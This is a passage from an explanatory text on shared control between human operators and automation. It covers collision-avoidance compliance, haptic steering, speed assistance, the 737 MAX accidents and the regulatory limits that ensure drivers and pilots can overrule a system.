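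The figures also depend on a strict scoring method. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when the crew receives an order to level off. After five seconds of reaction and three of standard acceleration, it is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute. The crew has responded correctly but has not reached the vertical speed the method requires. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. After eight seconds, 55% of crews were complying and another 31% were manoeuvring in the ordered direction, but too weakly. After 12 seconds, the shares were 54% and 28%.

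The choice of method matters most for the claim that crews do the opposite of what the system orders. OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, reported that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That figure comes from the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect overcounts opposite responses. With the second method, opposite responses to climb and descend orders were around 5%. The finding of low compliance with these orders is firmer, because compliance did not exceed 33% under either method.

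Above about 29,000 feet, crews correctly followed only 11 of 68 climb and descend orders by the strict measure at eight seconds. This does not fit well with the common explanation that pilots ignore advisories when they can see the other aircraft, because they are more likely to see it at low altitude. The radar study did not investigate the crews' reasons. Lack of practice may be one, because according to the *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the rarer orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time.

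In experiments reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automating the response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

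Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot or the flight director to help crews follow advisories. The flight director continuously shows the pilot how far to pitch, so the pilot doesn't have to work it out from a required vertical speed. This should help most when the pilot understands the advisory but does not pull or push hard enough.

Some crews never receive an order to climb or descend because the system is in the wrong mode. In a two-week sample of 122,068 flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 with the system set to give only traffic advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. The traffic display still shows other aircraft in this mode, so a crew may not notice that the system can no longer give these orders.

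### Two sources guiding in opposite directions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger plane and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system issued instructions for that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

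The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the order to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose screen did not show the advisories, repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their own system, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew obeyed a source of guidance that told it to descend, and either descent alone would have left the aircraft about 1,100 feet apart. A study of compliance would have counted the Boeing's crew as a success, even though their advisory depended on the Tupolev climbing. The designer of such a system has to consider what happens when only one of two operators follows its guidance.

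The rules at the time were not clear enough about which source had priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. According to OPSGROUP's summary of the rule, the only exception is a greater danger to the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall.

Even with a priority rule, the crew has to sort out two opposing orders in a few seconds. If the designer can connect the sources, it is better to detect the disagreement before both cues reach the operator. In a car, for example, a navigation voice should not tell the driver to move right while the lane display recommends left. If the designer cannot connect them, the operator needs to practise responding to conflicting cues that are active at the same time.

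### Four ways to signal the speed limit

The European Union requires intelligent speed assistance in new cars. The system estimates the speed limit, usually from a camera, a map or both, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The sound or vibration follows a visual signal if the driver keeps speeding. With every option, the driver must be able to exceed the limit and switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

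These four options satisfy the same rule but give the driver different things to do. A driver who has good reason to exceed the displayed limit, perhaps because the map is out of date, has to put up with the noise if the system uses sound, or press harder if it uses a pedal or speed control. A pedal can also resist in proportion to the excess speed, like the car-following pedal described earlier, whereas a simple buzzer gives the same signal at 2 km/h over the limit as at 20.

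A simulator experiment by Adell and colleagues compared eight ways of supporting safe speed and following distance. According to Pandey's (2021) summary in *Buzz Buzz*, a pedal force combined with a vibrating seat belt led to the smallest share of time in unsafe situations, the largest improvement in reaction times and the most positive ratings. Drivers also liked the visual cues, but they liked sound least. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the pedal and how much from the belt.

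Good results in a simulator do not show which drivers will leave the system on. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*, analysed British field trials in which drivers could overrule automatic speed control. The system reduced excessive speeding and made speeds less variable. But drivers tended to overrule it on the roads where it was probably most needed, and those who overruled it most were the ones who stood to benefit most.

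A designer who looks only at average speed can therefore miss the drivers they most want to reach. The European system comes back on every time the vehicle starts, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off on each trip. A manufacturer can count how often drivers do this and compare it with how often the system had the wrong speed limit.

### Vibration for people who are not watching the road

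Vibration can reach someone whose eyes and ears are busy. Multiple resource theory, a model of how people divide their attention, predicts that tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Such tasks can still interfere if they require the same kind of thinking. For example, reading a book while listening to the news is hard because both involve language.

Pandey tested vibration cues in a doctoral experiment on occupants of a simulated car that did all the driving. An armband with two small vibrating devices, about 11 cm apart, signalled what lay ahead. The cues gave information rather than guidance, since they did not recommend any action, but they show how much meaning vibration can carry.

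In the first phase, 14 students learned seven vibration patterns in ten minutes and tried to identify them while playing the phone game Fruit Ninja. They recognised about 80% of the patterns with the smaller of two armbands. Pandey dropped the two patterns that people recognised least across both armbands, which raised the figure to about 86%. The remaining five stood for an accident, a traffic jam, road works, an animal on the road and a closed road.

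In the second phase, 134 students aged 18 to 24 played the same game during a simulated 23-minute journey, including pauses for questions. Half of them received a vibration 25 seconds before each event.

| Measure | With vibration | Without vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road screen | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Average game score | 120 | 109 |

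The difference in game scores was not statistically significant, so the cues apparently did not disturb the game. Participants rated the cues' disruptiveness at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they gave fewer correct answers about road works than about the other events, probably because the pattern for road works was hard to tell from the one for an animal. One pattern had four pulses on each device in turn, and the other had five pulses that alternated between the devices. Pandey and experienced pilot participants had found the two patterns clearly different, so designers should test such patterns on people who have never used them.

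Participants with the vibrating armband looked at the road about a quarter as often as those without it. Pandey treats this as a benefit, because they could keep playing and still answer questions about the road. It could equally be a danger for someone who might have to take over. Because these participants checked the road less, a missing or wrong vibration would leave them with less information than the people who had no armband.

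The comparison also gave the armband an advantage, because its wearers had just practised a vibration code for the five possible events, while the other participants had only memorised a list of the events. The wearers could therefore identify an event by remembering its pattern, without knowing where the other vehicles were. Nobody had to take control, so the experiment cannot show whether the cues would have helped them drive.

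### Adding a display to the steering force

A visual display can show things that a force cannot, such as several paths at once. *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (Vreugdenhil, 2019) combined a guiding wheel with a display of the field of safe travel, meaning the paths the car can take without leaving the road. The design follows ecological interface design, which makes the limits of a task directly visible so that operators can find their own solutions.

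The display drew five curved lines on the simulated road. One showed the path the car would take if it kept turning at its current rate, and the other four showed moderate and maximum turns to each side. The radius of each curve is R = v/r, where v is the car's speed and r is its rate of turn. At 24 metres per second, a moderate turn of 0.08 radians per second has a radius of 300 metres, and the maximum turn of 0.33 radians per second has a radius of about 73 metres. A line turned red if following it would take the car off the road within 0.9 seconds.

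Twenty-six people drove without support, with the display, with the steering force and with both. Obstacles 2 metres wide appeared in their lane either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead. The table gives the averages for the more urgent obstacles.

| Support | Time until the car had moved far enough sideways | Gap to the obstacle | Gap to the left edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 s | 1.13 m | 1.48 m |
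| Display | 1.56 s | 0.99 m | 1.62 m |
| Steering force | 1.47 s | 1.35 m | 1.26 m |
| Both | 1.47 s | 1.26 m | 1.34 m |

The force, but not the display, made drivers move aside slightly sooner. The force also made them overshoot and move further across the road, because their own effort added to the motor's. With the display added, they stayed further from the edge and closer to the obstacle. On straight stretches without obstacles, the display helped more than the force, cutting the rate of steering reversals by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the force alone.

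The effect on conflict was small and mixed. With the display, drivers did 4% less work against the motor for urgent obstacles and 8% less for the others. But the share of time they spent in conflict rose from 49% to 51% for urgent obstacles and from 37% to 40% for the others. Peak torque during conflict did not change significantly. Drivers gave the combination the highest acceptance rating, 8.2 out of 10, but this was not significantly higher than the 7.6 for the force alone.

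These results don't show whether displaying the reason for the guidance reduces conflict, because Vreugdenhil deliberately left the obstacles and the system's intended path off the display. Drivers could see where the car might go, but they couldn't see where the motor was steering it until the car had started to turn. Showing more options can also encourage disagreement, since a driver who sees three safe paths has less reason to accept the one the wheel is steering toward. A direct test would compare this display with one that marks the obstacle and the planned path. It would also include runs in which the system misses something, because Vreugdenhil's system never failed.

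### Comparing the cues

Pandey reviews several experiments that compared cues directly. Scott and Gray found that drivers responded to a rear-end collision warning fastest when they felt it, and significantly faster than when they saw it. Van Erp and van Veen found that seat vibrations led to faster reactions and a lower workload than a navigation screen did. In a study by Lee and colleagues, drivers found a vibrating seat less annoying than sound.

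Using more senses in a signal does not always speed up the response. For lane-departure warnings, Stanley found that a vibrating seat alone produced faster reactions than sound or the two together, although drivers trusted the combination most. For requests to take over from automation, however, Yun and Yang found that sight, sound and vibration together worked best and a visual signal alone worked worst. A person who has stopped driving may need a stronger signal than one who is already steering. Politis and colleagues found that warnings became more annoying as they used more senses.

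Vibration can also be imprecise. Petermeijer and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly to a vibration that moved across the seat to indicate a direction than to a static one. A buzz on the left arm can mean that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left. Straughn and colleagues found that drivers did better steering away from the buzz when the warning came early, and toward it when the warning came late. Vreugdenhil points out that a vibrating steering wheel could mean lane departure, drowsiness or some other warning unless a display explains it.

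The table combines these findings with the aviation evidence. Its entries are judgements, because no experiment compared all four cues on the same task.

| Cue | Speed of response | Precision | Annoyance | What it can convey about the reason | How the operator refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or light | Slow if the operator is looking elsewhere | High, down to the exact control input | Usually low | The object, the planned path and other options | By not acting |
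| Sound or speech | Fast, even if the operator is looking elsewhere | Low for tones; words can name an action | Often the highest | A few words | By not acting, though the sound may continue |
| Vibration | Often faster than sight or sound | A side, or one of a few learned patterns | Usually lower than sound | A learned category, such as "road works" | By not acting |
| Force on the control | Very fast, because the control can move before the operator decides | High, with direction and amount | High when the operator disagrees | Almost nothing beyond the direction | By holding against it |

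For the cyclist at the edge of the lane, the table suggests combining a light steering force with a display that outlines each road user the system has taken into account. If the cyclist has no outline, an attentive driver can tell before the wheel starts to pull that the planned path doesn't account for them. The outlines must come from the software that plans the path, because a separate camera system could outline the cyclist even while the wheel pulls toward them.

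## Making sure the operator can overrule the system

If the display shows no outline around the cyclist, the driver can tell that the wheel is about to pull the wrong way. To protect the cyclist, the driver must still turn the wheel against the motor in time. Final authority therefore depends on four conditions, and a system can meet any three of them and fail the fourth.

1. **Enough strength.** The operator can move the control against the guidance. This fails if the motor is stronger than the driver's arms.
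2. **Enough time.** The operator can act before the harm is done. This fails if a light wheel swerves so fast that the car reaches the bicycle before the driver reacts.
3. **Knowing that one may overrule.** The operator knows how to overrule the system and that doing so is allowed. This fails if the driver thinks that the car must have a good reason to pull right, or that fighting the wheel will damage it.
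4. **Noticing that one should.** The operator realizes that the system is wrong. This fails if the driver is looking at a phone, or is looking at the road and trusts the system to deal with the cyclist.

### Enough strength

Regulations limit the force a driver needs at the rim of the wheel to overrule the guidance, while engineers usually set the guidance as a torque, which is the force multiplied by the wheel's radius. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, a limit of 50 newtons allows a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton-metres. On a wheel with a radius of 0.25 metres, the same limit allows 12.5 newton-metres, so the motor can be stronger.

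The 50-newton figure comes from two international rules. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), on steering equipment, requires that drivers can overrule steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. An amendment published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets a 50-newton limit on the force needed to overrule emergency steering, in which the car steers around an obstacle by itself. Regulation 79 covers each type of steering function separately, so the designer of a lane-keeping wheel should check the clause for that type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the same limit for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises.

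Associations of carmakers and suppliers tested the limit on a bench. *OICA-CLEPA bench study*, a summary on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, reports that all participants agreed 50 newtons was easy to handle and suitable for corrective, continuous and emergency steering. But people at a test bench expect the force and aren't driving in traffic, and the associations represent the companies that have to meet the limit.

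The emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggests that a driver in traffic may find 50 newtons much harder to overcome. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, their strong guidance amounts to about 52 newtons when the wheel is 30 degrees from the system's angle. That is almost exactly the legal limit, yet most drivers could not overpower the guidance in time when it swerved wrongly. A system at the limit can therefore comply with the law and still leave a surprised driver unable to overrule it in time.

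Designers can choose a much lower limit. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, capped their guidance at 5 newton-metres, or about 26 newtons at the rim of the same wheel. The guidance grew stronger as the car moved further from the recommended path, but a driver who used more torque than the cap could always overpower it. The motor and its gearing could have produced 70 newton-metres, or 368 newtons at the rim, which few drivers could resist for long. If only a software setting limits such a motor, a fault in that setting could leave the driver unable to overrule the system. A weaker motor, or a separate circuit that cuts the current, is a safer way to enforce the cap.

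The 50-newton limit is also the same however long the driver has to keep pushing. Holding the wheel for two seconds to pass one cyclist is very different from holding it for a minute beside a long line of them, so a designer should test both.

### Enough time

Regulation 171 allows lane keeping in a passenger car to produce a sideways acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared. That acceleration can increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second.

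Now suppose a fault steers the car toward the edge of the lane exactly at these limits. The acceleration reaches its maximum after 0.6 seconds, when the car has moved 18 centimetres. After that, its sideways movement in metres is

y = 0.18 + 0.9·(t − 0.6) + 1.5·(t − 0.6)²,

where t is the time in seconds since the fault began. The car reaches the line after about 1.05 seconds. A driver who needs a second to react has almost no room left, however light the wheel is.

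Even if the acceleration were limited to 1 metre per second squared, the car would still reach the line after about 1.4 seconds, and the system could no longer steer through the bends in Huijsing's simulator, which require 2.4 metres per second squared at 80 km/h. A better approach is to let the limit depend on the road, so that the system can steer hard only where the map and the camera both show a bend.

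Regulation 171 addresses this problem with a separate requirement called controllability. Manufacturers must design the system so that the driver can still control its actions even after a failure, taking the driver's reaction time into account. The regulation suggests limiting the steering output, changing the car's position in the lane, and monitoring the driver, but the manufacturer chooses the approach and the approval authority assesses it. Meeting the acceleration limits therefore does not by itself show that drivers have enough time to react.

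### Knowing that one may overrule

Under Regulation 171, the driver must be able to switch the system off at any time and overrule it with the pedals or the steering wheel. What happens afterwards depends on which control the driver uses.

| Control | What overrules the system | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Braking harder than the system | Speed assistance stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
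| Accelerator | Accelerating more than the system | Speed assistance resumes, up to the current maximum speed |
| Steering wheel | Steering, with an effort of no more than 50 N | The system may stay active, but must give the driver's input priority for as long as it lasts |

Drivers can easily forget these differences. A driver who brakes for a cyclist and then releases the pedal has to control the speed, but a driver who steers around the same cyclist may feel the wheel start to pull again as soon as they relax. The manufacturer must explain free of charge how to overrule the system, but according to the regulation's introduction, neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the explanation.

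Drivers will probably learn more from practicing an override. During a first drive, a car could prompt the driver to steer against a gentle pull on an empty stretch of road, so that they learn how much force it takes and that nothing bad happens. Operators also need to know which source of guidance has priority. The Tupolev captain at Überlingen had the strength and time to make the plane climb, but he believed he should obey the controller.

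### Noticing that one should

Carmakers cannot directly measure whether a driver has noticed a mistake, so regulators require them to measure where the driver's eyes and hands are. The table shows how quickly a system approved under the original version of Regulation 171 must respond at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Response | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
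| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or up to 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or a haptic signal | 8 s | 15 s, or up to 20 s |
| Order to steer without assistance | 13 s | Not specified |
| Start of a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or up to 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in the 5 seconds before the first request to look at the road, and 650 metres in 18 seconds. A driver can also count as attentive again after a glance of only 0.2 seconds, the minimum required. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short periods of looking away, but does not specify how.

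The European Union's rule on advanced driver distraction warning, Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, sets a stricter limit for distraction at higher speeds. It has covered all new cars since 7 July 2026, including those without steering assistance. The car must warn a driver who looks away for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 to 50 km/h, or for 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. The two rules define looking away differently, so a manufacturer cannot simply use one timer for both. The European Union also prepared its position for a March 2026 vote on a UN regulation about distraction warnings.

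Both rules can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but neither can make the driver notice that the car is steering toward a cyclist. Regulation 171 states that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is thinking about something else. A driver who is looking at the bicycle and assumes that the car will go around it passes every check. To notice the mistake, the driver needs to see what the system plans to do, for example through the outlines in the display described in the previous section.

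### When the car starts a manoeuvre by itself

When a car can decide to change lanes, it matters whether the system must ask the driver for permission or only give the driver a chance to object. Under the original Regulation 171, a driver could command a manoeuvre or confirm one that the system proposed. If the driver did not respond, the car stayed in its lane. The text also mentioned manoeuvres that the system starts itself and called for at least 3 seconds' notice where possible, but it left the specific requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a later amendment, adopted by 41 votes to 0, removed these references to avoid misinterpretation.

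In January 2026, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft that greatly extends such manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the changes, which cover manoeuvres on roads other than motorways and manoeuvres made while the system does not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would need to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities.

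With these changes, a driver who does nothing allows the manoeuvre to go ahead. The driver has 3 seconds to notice the announcement, check for a cyclist alongside and decide whether to stop the car, which travels about 42 metres in that time at 50 km/h. Under the confirmation rule, a daydreaming driver would have prevented the manoeuvre by not responding. The original regulation allows lane changes on roads with cyclists only if the system can avoid putting them at risk, but the driver is there partly for the cases in which it fails.

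Several participants questioned the draft. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought that the other changes might bring these systems too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the rules keep changing, but does not show that drivers can supervise the new manoeuvres. The European Transport Safety Council argues that they cannot do so reliably, because a driver looking at the road may still not be ready to intervene.

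A UN committee adopted the changes in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN amendments usually take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, and older approvals can remain valid for years. A late change summarised by GlobalAutoRegs sets 1 September 2029 as a date from which certain approvals will no longer be accepted. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes further amendments due for a vote in November 2026. Anyone judging a particular car therefore has to find out which version of the rules its manufacturer used.

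### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

Aircraft manufacturers disagree on whether pilots should be able to exceed a flight computer's limits. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls will not bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

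A hard limit is useful when a pilot has to act quickly and without much precision. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will make the aircraft climb as hard as it safely can. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to maneuver, but can exceed the limit in an emergency that the designers did not foresee. Supporters of soft limits often mention a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered after pulling about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but did not destroy it. However, a computer with hard limits might have prevented the dive, so the example does not clearly favor soft limits.

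The main danger of a hard limit is that the computer may apply it when the aircraft is nowhere near it. On 7 October 2008, false data about the angle at which the wing met the air caused a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch down twice off Western Australia. The captain noticed the problem at once and pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. Australian investigators found that at least 110 passengers were injured.

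### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX shows how operators can lose final authority even when they have several ways to overrule the system. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing's angle to the air was too high. The original design relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could stop MCAS with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside the seat.

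On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the thumb switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous day, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They used the cutout switches and completed the flight.

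The Lion Air crew could therefore overpower MCAS and had several minutes to do so, but they did not clearly understand what they were counteracting. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee noted that the flight manuals and training did not cover MCAS. The same sensor fault made the control column shake and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings, which distracted the crew from the stabiliser. The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

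By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. When a sensor failed, the crew used the cutout switches, as instructed. But the engines were still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying very fast, and the first officer reported that the manual wheel did not work. At high speed, the load on the stabiliser can make the wheel too hard for pilots to turn. The electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

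In the first accident, the crew did not know enough about MCAS, and in the second, the approved way to overrule it took too much strength. Testing the cutout switches on the ground would have revealed neither problem. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time both indicate too high an angle of attack. It also limits MCAS so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column, which is the first thing most pilots would do.

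When the system pulls the steering wheel the wrong way, a driver's first response is to turn it back, so doing that has to be enough to overrule the system. A driver passing a cyclist has no time to look for an off switch in a menu, or even a button on the dashboard, though either may satisfy a rule that requires an override.

### Who changes the strength of the guidance

A cap protects the operator from guidance that is too strong, but many designers also want the strength to vary below the cap. They may want more support when the operator is tired and less when the operator disagrees. The table compares five signals the system can use to adjust the guidance strength.

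| Signal | Who changes the authority | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate grip or firm input | The operator, on purpose | A startled operator grips the control without meaning to send a signal |
| Muscle activity | The operator, often without intending to | The same tension can mean disagreement, fear or a bumpy road |
| Distraction | The system, after checking the operator's eyes | Guidance is strongest just as the operator looks up and sees the mistake |
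| System's confidence | The system, from its own estimate | Guidance becomes stronger when the system is confidently wrong |
| Learned network | Software that combines many signals | Nobody can easily predict what a given action by the operator will do |

In the H-Mode flight simulator, the pilot gave a deliberate signal through sustained, firm input, while Chen and colleagues relied on the system's confidence. These approaches differ most when the system is wrong. The pilot can change the H-Mode at that moment, but the confidence of Chen and colleagues' system may stay high.

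It is not obvious whether a tighter grip should weaken guidance or strengthen it. Wang and colleagues tested both in a simulator with ten men aged 20 to 25, who changed lanes twice at 50 km/h. An armband measured the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. In one setting, the strength K of the guidance fell as this activity rose:

K = 1 − (muscle activity ÷ activity at maximum grip).

In the opposite setting, K rose from 0 to 1 as the driver gripped harder. With fixed guidance, K was either 0.5 or 1.

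| Setting | Average driver torque | Distance from lane centre after the first lane change |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.10 N·m | 0.44 m |
| Fixed, K = 0.5 | 0.79 N·m | 0.40 m |
| Fixed, K = 1 | 0.60 N·m | 0.34 m |
| Weaker with a tighter grip | 0.66 N·m | 0.28 m |
| Stronger with a tighter grip | 0.88 N·m | 0.41 m |

Wang and colleagues conclude that guidance should weaken when the driver grips harder. But drivers used only about 8% of their maximum muscle activity on average, so the guidance strength, K, was about 0.92 in the setting that weakened with grip and 0.08 in the setting that strengthened with it. The experiment therefore mostly compared strong guidance with weak guidance. The difference in lane position between the weakening setting and fixed strong guidance was not statistically significant. The weakening setting did produce smaller peak steering angles, so it may have helped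 during brief moments of effort.

Tensing their muscles would not have been a practical way for drivers to overrule the system either, because they had to reach half of their maximum muscle activity to halve the guidance. The 5-newton-metre cap gave these drivers the final say, however they gripped the wheel.

### When a network decides

A learned network can combine far more information than a grip sensor provides, but it can also make taking control harder for the operator. In *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people steer a magnetic robot 4 millimetres long through a model of branching blood vessels. The operator held a haptic device in each hand, and each device controlled an arm with a magnet at its tip. The software used input blending for each arm.

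The network set α, the machine's share of each command, from camera images, grip forces and the robot's distance from the walls. The researchers capped α at 0.9 so that the operator kept at least 10% of the authority. But that share does not give the operator the final say. If α is at the cap and the software commands an arm to move 1 millimetre to the right while the operator commands 1 millimetre to the left, the arm moves 0.8 millimetres to the right. The operator would have to command 9 millimetres to the left to keep it still.

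The operator also feels less of the disagreement as the machine's share grows. The force on each hand is

F = F_wall + (1 − α)·F_guide,

where F_wall pushes away from the vessel walls and F_guide pulls toward the planned path. At α = 0.9, the guiding force is only a tenth of its full strength. Fading the force avoids pushing an operator who has little influence on the movement anyway. But it also means that the hand receives the least information about the machine's plan when the machine is doing the most.

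Before each session, the operator squeezed the device once with a normal grip and once with a deliberate overriding grip. The software used these to calculate the operator's intent,

I = (F_grip − F_normal)/(F_override − F_normal),

which is 0 for a normal grip and 1 for an overriding one. This sounds like a way to take control, but grip is only one input to the network, and no rule sets α to zero when I reaches 1. Three researchers had labelled the training images with suitable values of α, based on the robot's position, nearby branches, the curve of its path and how well the camera could see it. None of these factors is the operator's wish to take over. The network could therefore learn that people grip harder at difficult branches without learning to obey them when they do.

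When α varied, the eight participants touched the walls 0.45 times per run on average, compared with 1.92 times when α was fixed at 0.5 and 2.24 times without assistance. They also worked faster and reported less workload. But the person and the software had the same target, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed α changing or could take control when they wanted to.

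A designer could keep most of these benefits by adding a simple rule after the network:

α_used = the smaller of α and 0.9·(1 − I).

A normal grip leaves the network's choice unchanged, a grip halfway to the overriding one limits the machine's share of control to 45%, and a full overriding grip reduces it to zero. The transition may be less smooth, but that is a reasonable tradeoff if the operator is trying to stop a mistake. In the experiment, a method that switched abruptly to manual control near the target produced the least smooth movement.

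### When authority moves without the operator noticing

An operator can adapt to a fixed force, even an unpleasant one, because it behaves the same way every time. If the strength changes, the same hand movement can have a different effect a minute later. If it changes smoothly, the operator may never notice that the system's share of the command has grown. A person whose robot follows the path well may believe they are steering it even when the machine is providing 90% of the command.

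Mode indicators do not show how much of the control the machine has. Regulation 171 requires a system to show whether it is active or on stand-by, but the indicator stays the same if the machine's share of control rises from 20% to 80% while the system is active. A continuous display of the share would help if the operator can see it without looking away from the task. With a guiding wheel, the designer could also keep a small part of the force constant, so that the driver can still feel the system's intended direction when its confidence is low.

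Authority should also move toward the operator faster than it moves away. For example, the machine's share might rise by no more than 10 percentage points per second but fall within a few tenths of a second when the operator resists. It should not fall instantly, because if a driver is pushing against 5 newton-metres of motor torque and the motor suddenly stops, the driver's own effort will throw the wheel to the side.

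### A checklist for final authority

These questions apply to a wheel, stick or hand controller. Someone who did not design the system should answer them, with measurements where possible.

1. What is the greatest force the operator could ever need, measured at the point where they hold the control? Include the highest speed, the largest error and a failure of the software that limits the motor.
2. Can the weakest intended user hold that force with one hand, and for as long as the longest likely disagreement?
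3. If the system makes its worst possible mistake, how far does the machine move before a surprised person begins to respond? How much room is left?
4. Does the operator's natural first reaction overrule the system, without a button or a menu?
5. Does every approved way to overrule the system still work at high speed, under load and after another part has failed?
6. Has each operator overruled the system at least once in practice, and do they know when it will start again?
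7. If another person or system gives a conflicting instruction, does the operator know which one has priority?
8. What happens if the operator does nothing? For any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the system were wrong, doing nothing should stop it.
9. Can an attentive operator tell from the display or the control that the system has missed something, before it acts?
10. If the strength of the guidance changes, what signal changes it, and can the operator both notice the change and reverse it?
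11. Is there one deliberate action that always brings the machine's share to zero, whatever a learned model recommends?
12. Do the logs record the machine's share, the force on the control and the operator's input together, so that an investigator can tell who was in control?

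## How operators behave when the guidance is good

When a system is good, its guidance is usually sensible and drivers seldom need to overrule it. They steer more accurately and find the work easier, but they may also drive faster, pay less attention to the road, or resist the guidance even when the suggested path is fine.

### More accurate steering

In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a winding lane 2.2 metres wide. Cones marked the lane for 13.9 km, and a red dot appeared on the screen whenever a driver hit one. The drivers chose their own speed.

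Each person drove without guidance and with three versions of it. The first pulled continuously toward the lane centre. The second did the same up to 125 km/h, then faded to zero by 130 km/h. The third allowed a tolerance band, and began to pull only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 20 cm from the centre.

| Measure | No guidance | Continuous | Fading above 125 km/h | Tolerance band |
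|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.087 m | 0.074 m | 0.074 m | 0.086 m |
| Time off the road | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |

Average deviation from the lane centre is a poor measure of safety. Continuous guidance brought the car 1.3 cm closer to the centre on average. De Winter and colleagues call such gains modest, and a driver would be unlikely to notice this one on an ordinary road, where a car may have 90 cm on either side. Guidance that acted only on large errors hardly changed the average, but it nearly halved the time off the road. Designers should therefore measure how often the car leaves its lane and how far it goes.

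The drivers also had only 20 cm to spare on each side, so they made many errors that the guidance could prevent. An alert driver on a normal road makes far fewer. When Petermeijer and colleagues tested guidance on a wider road, it reduced the average deviation from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm. That improvement is bigger in centimetres but probably less useful, because a car 23 cm from the centre of a wide lane is in no danger.

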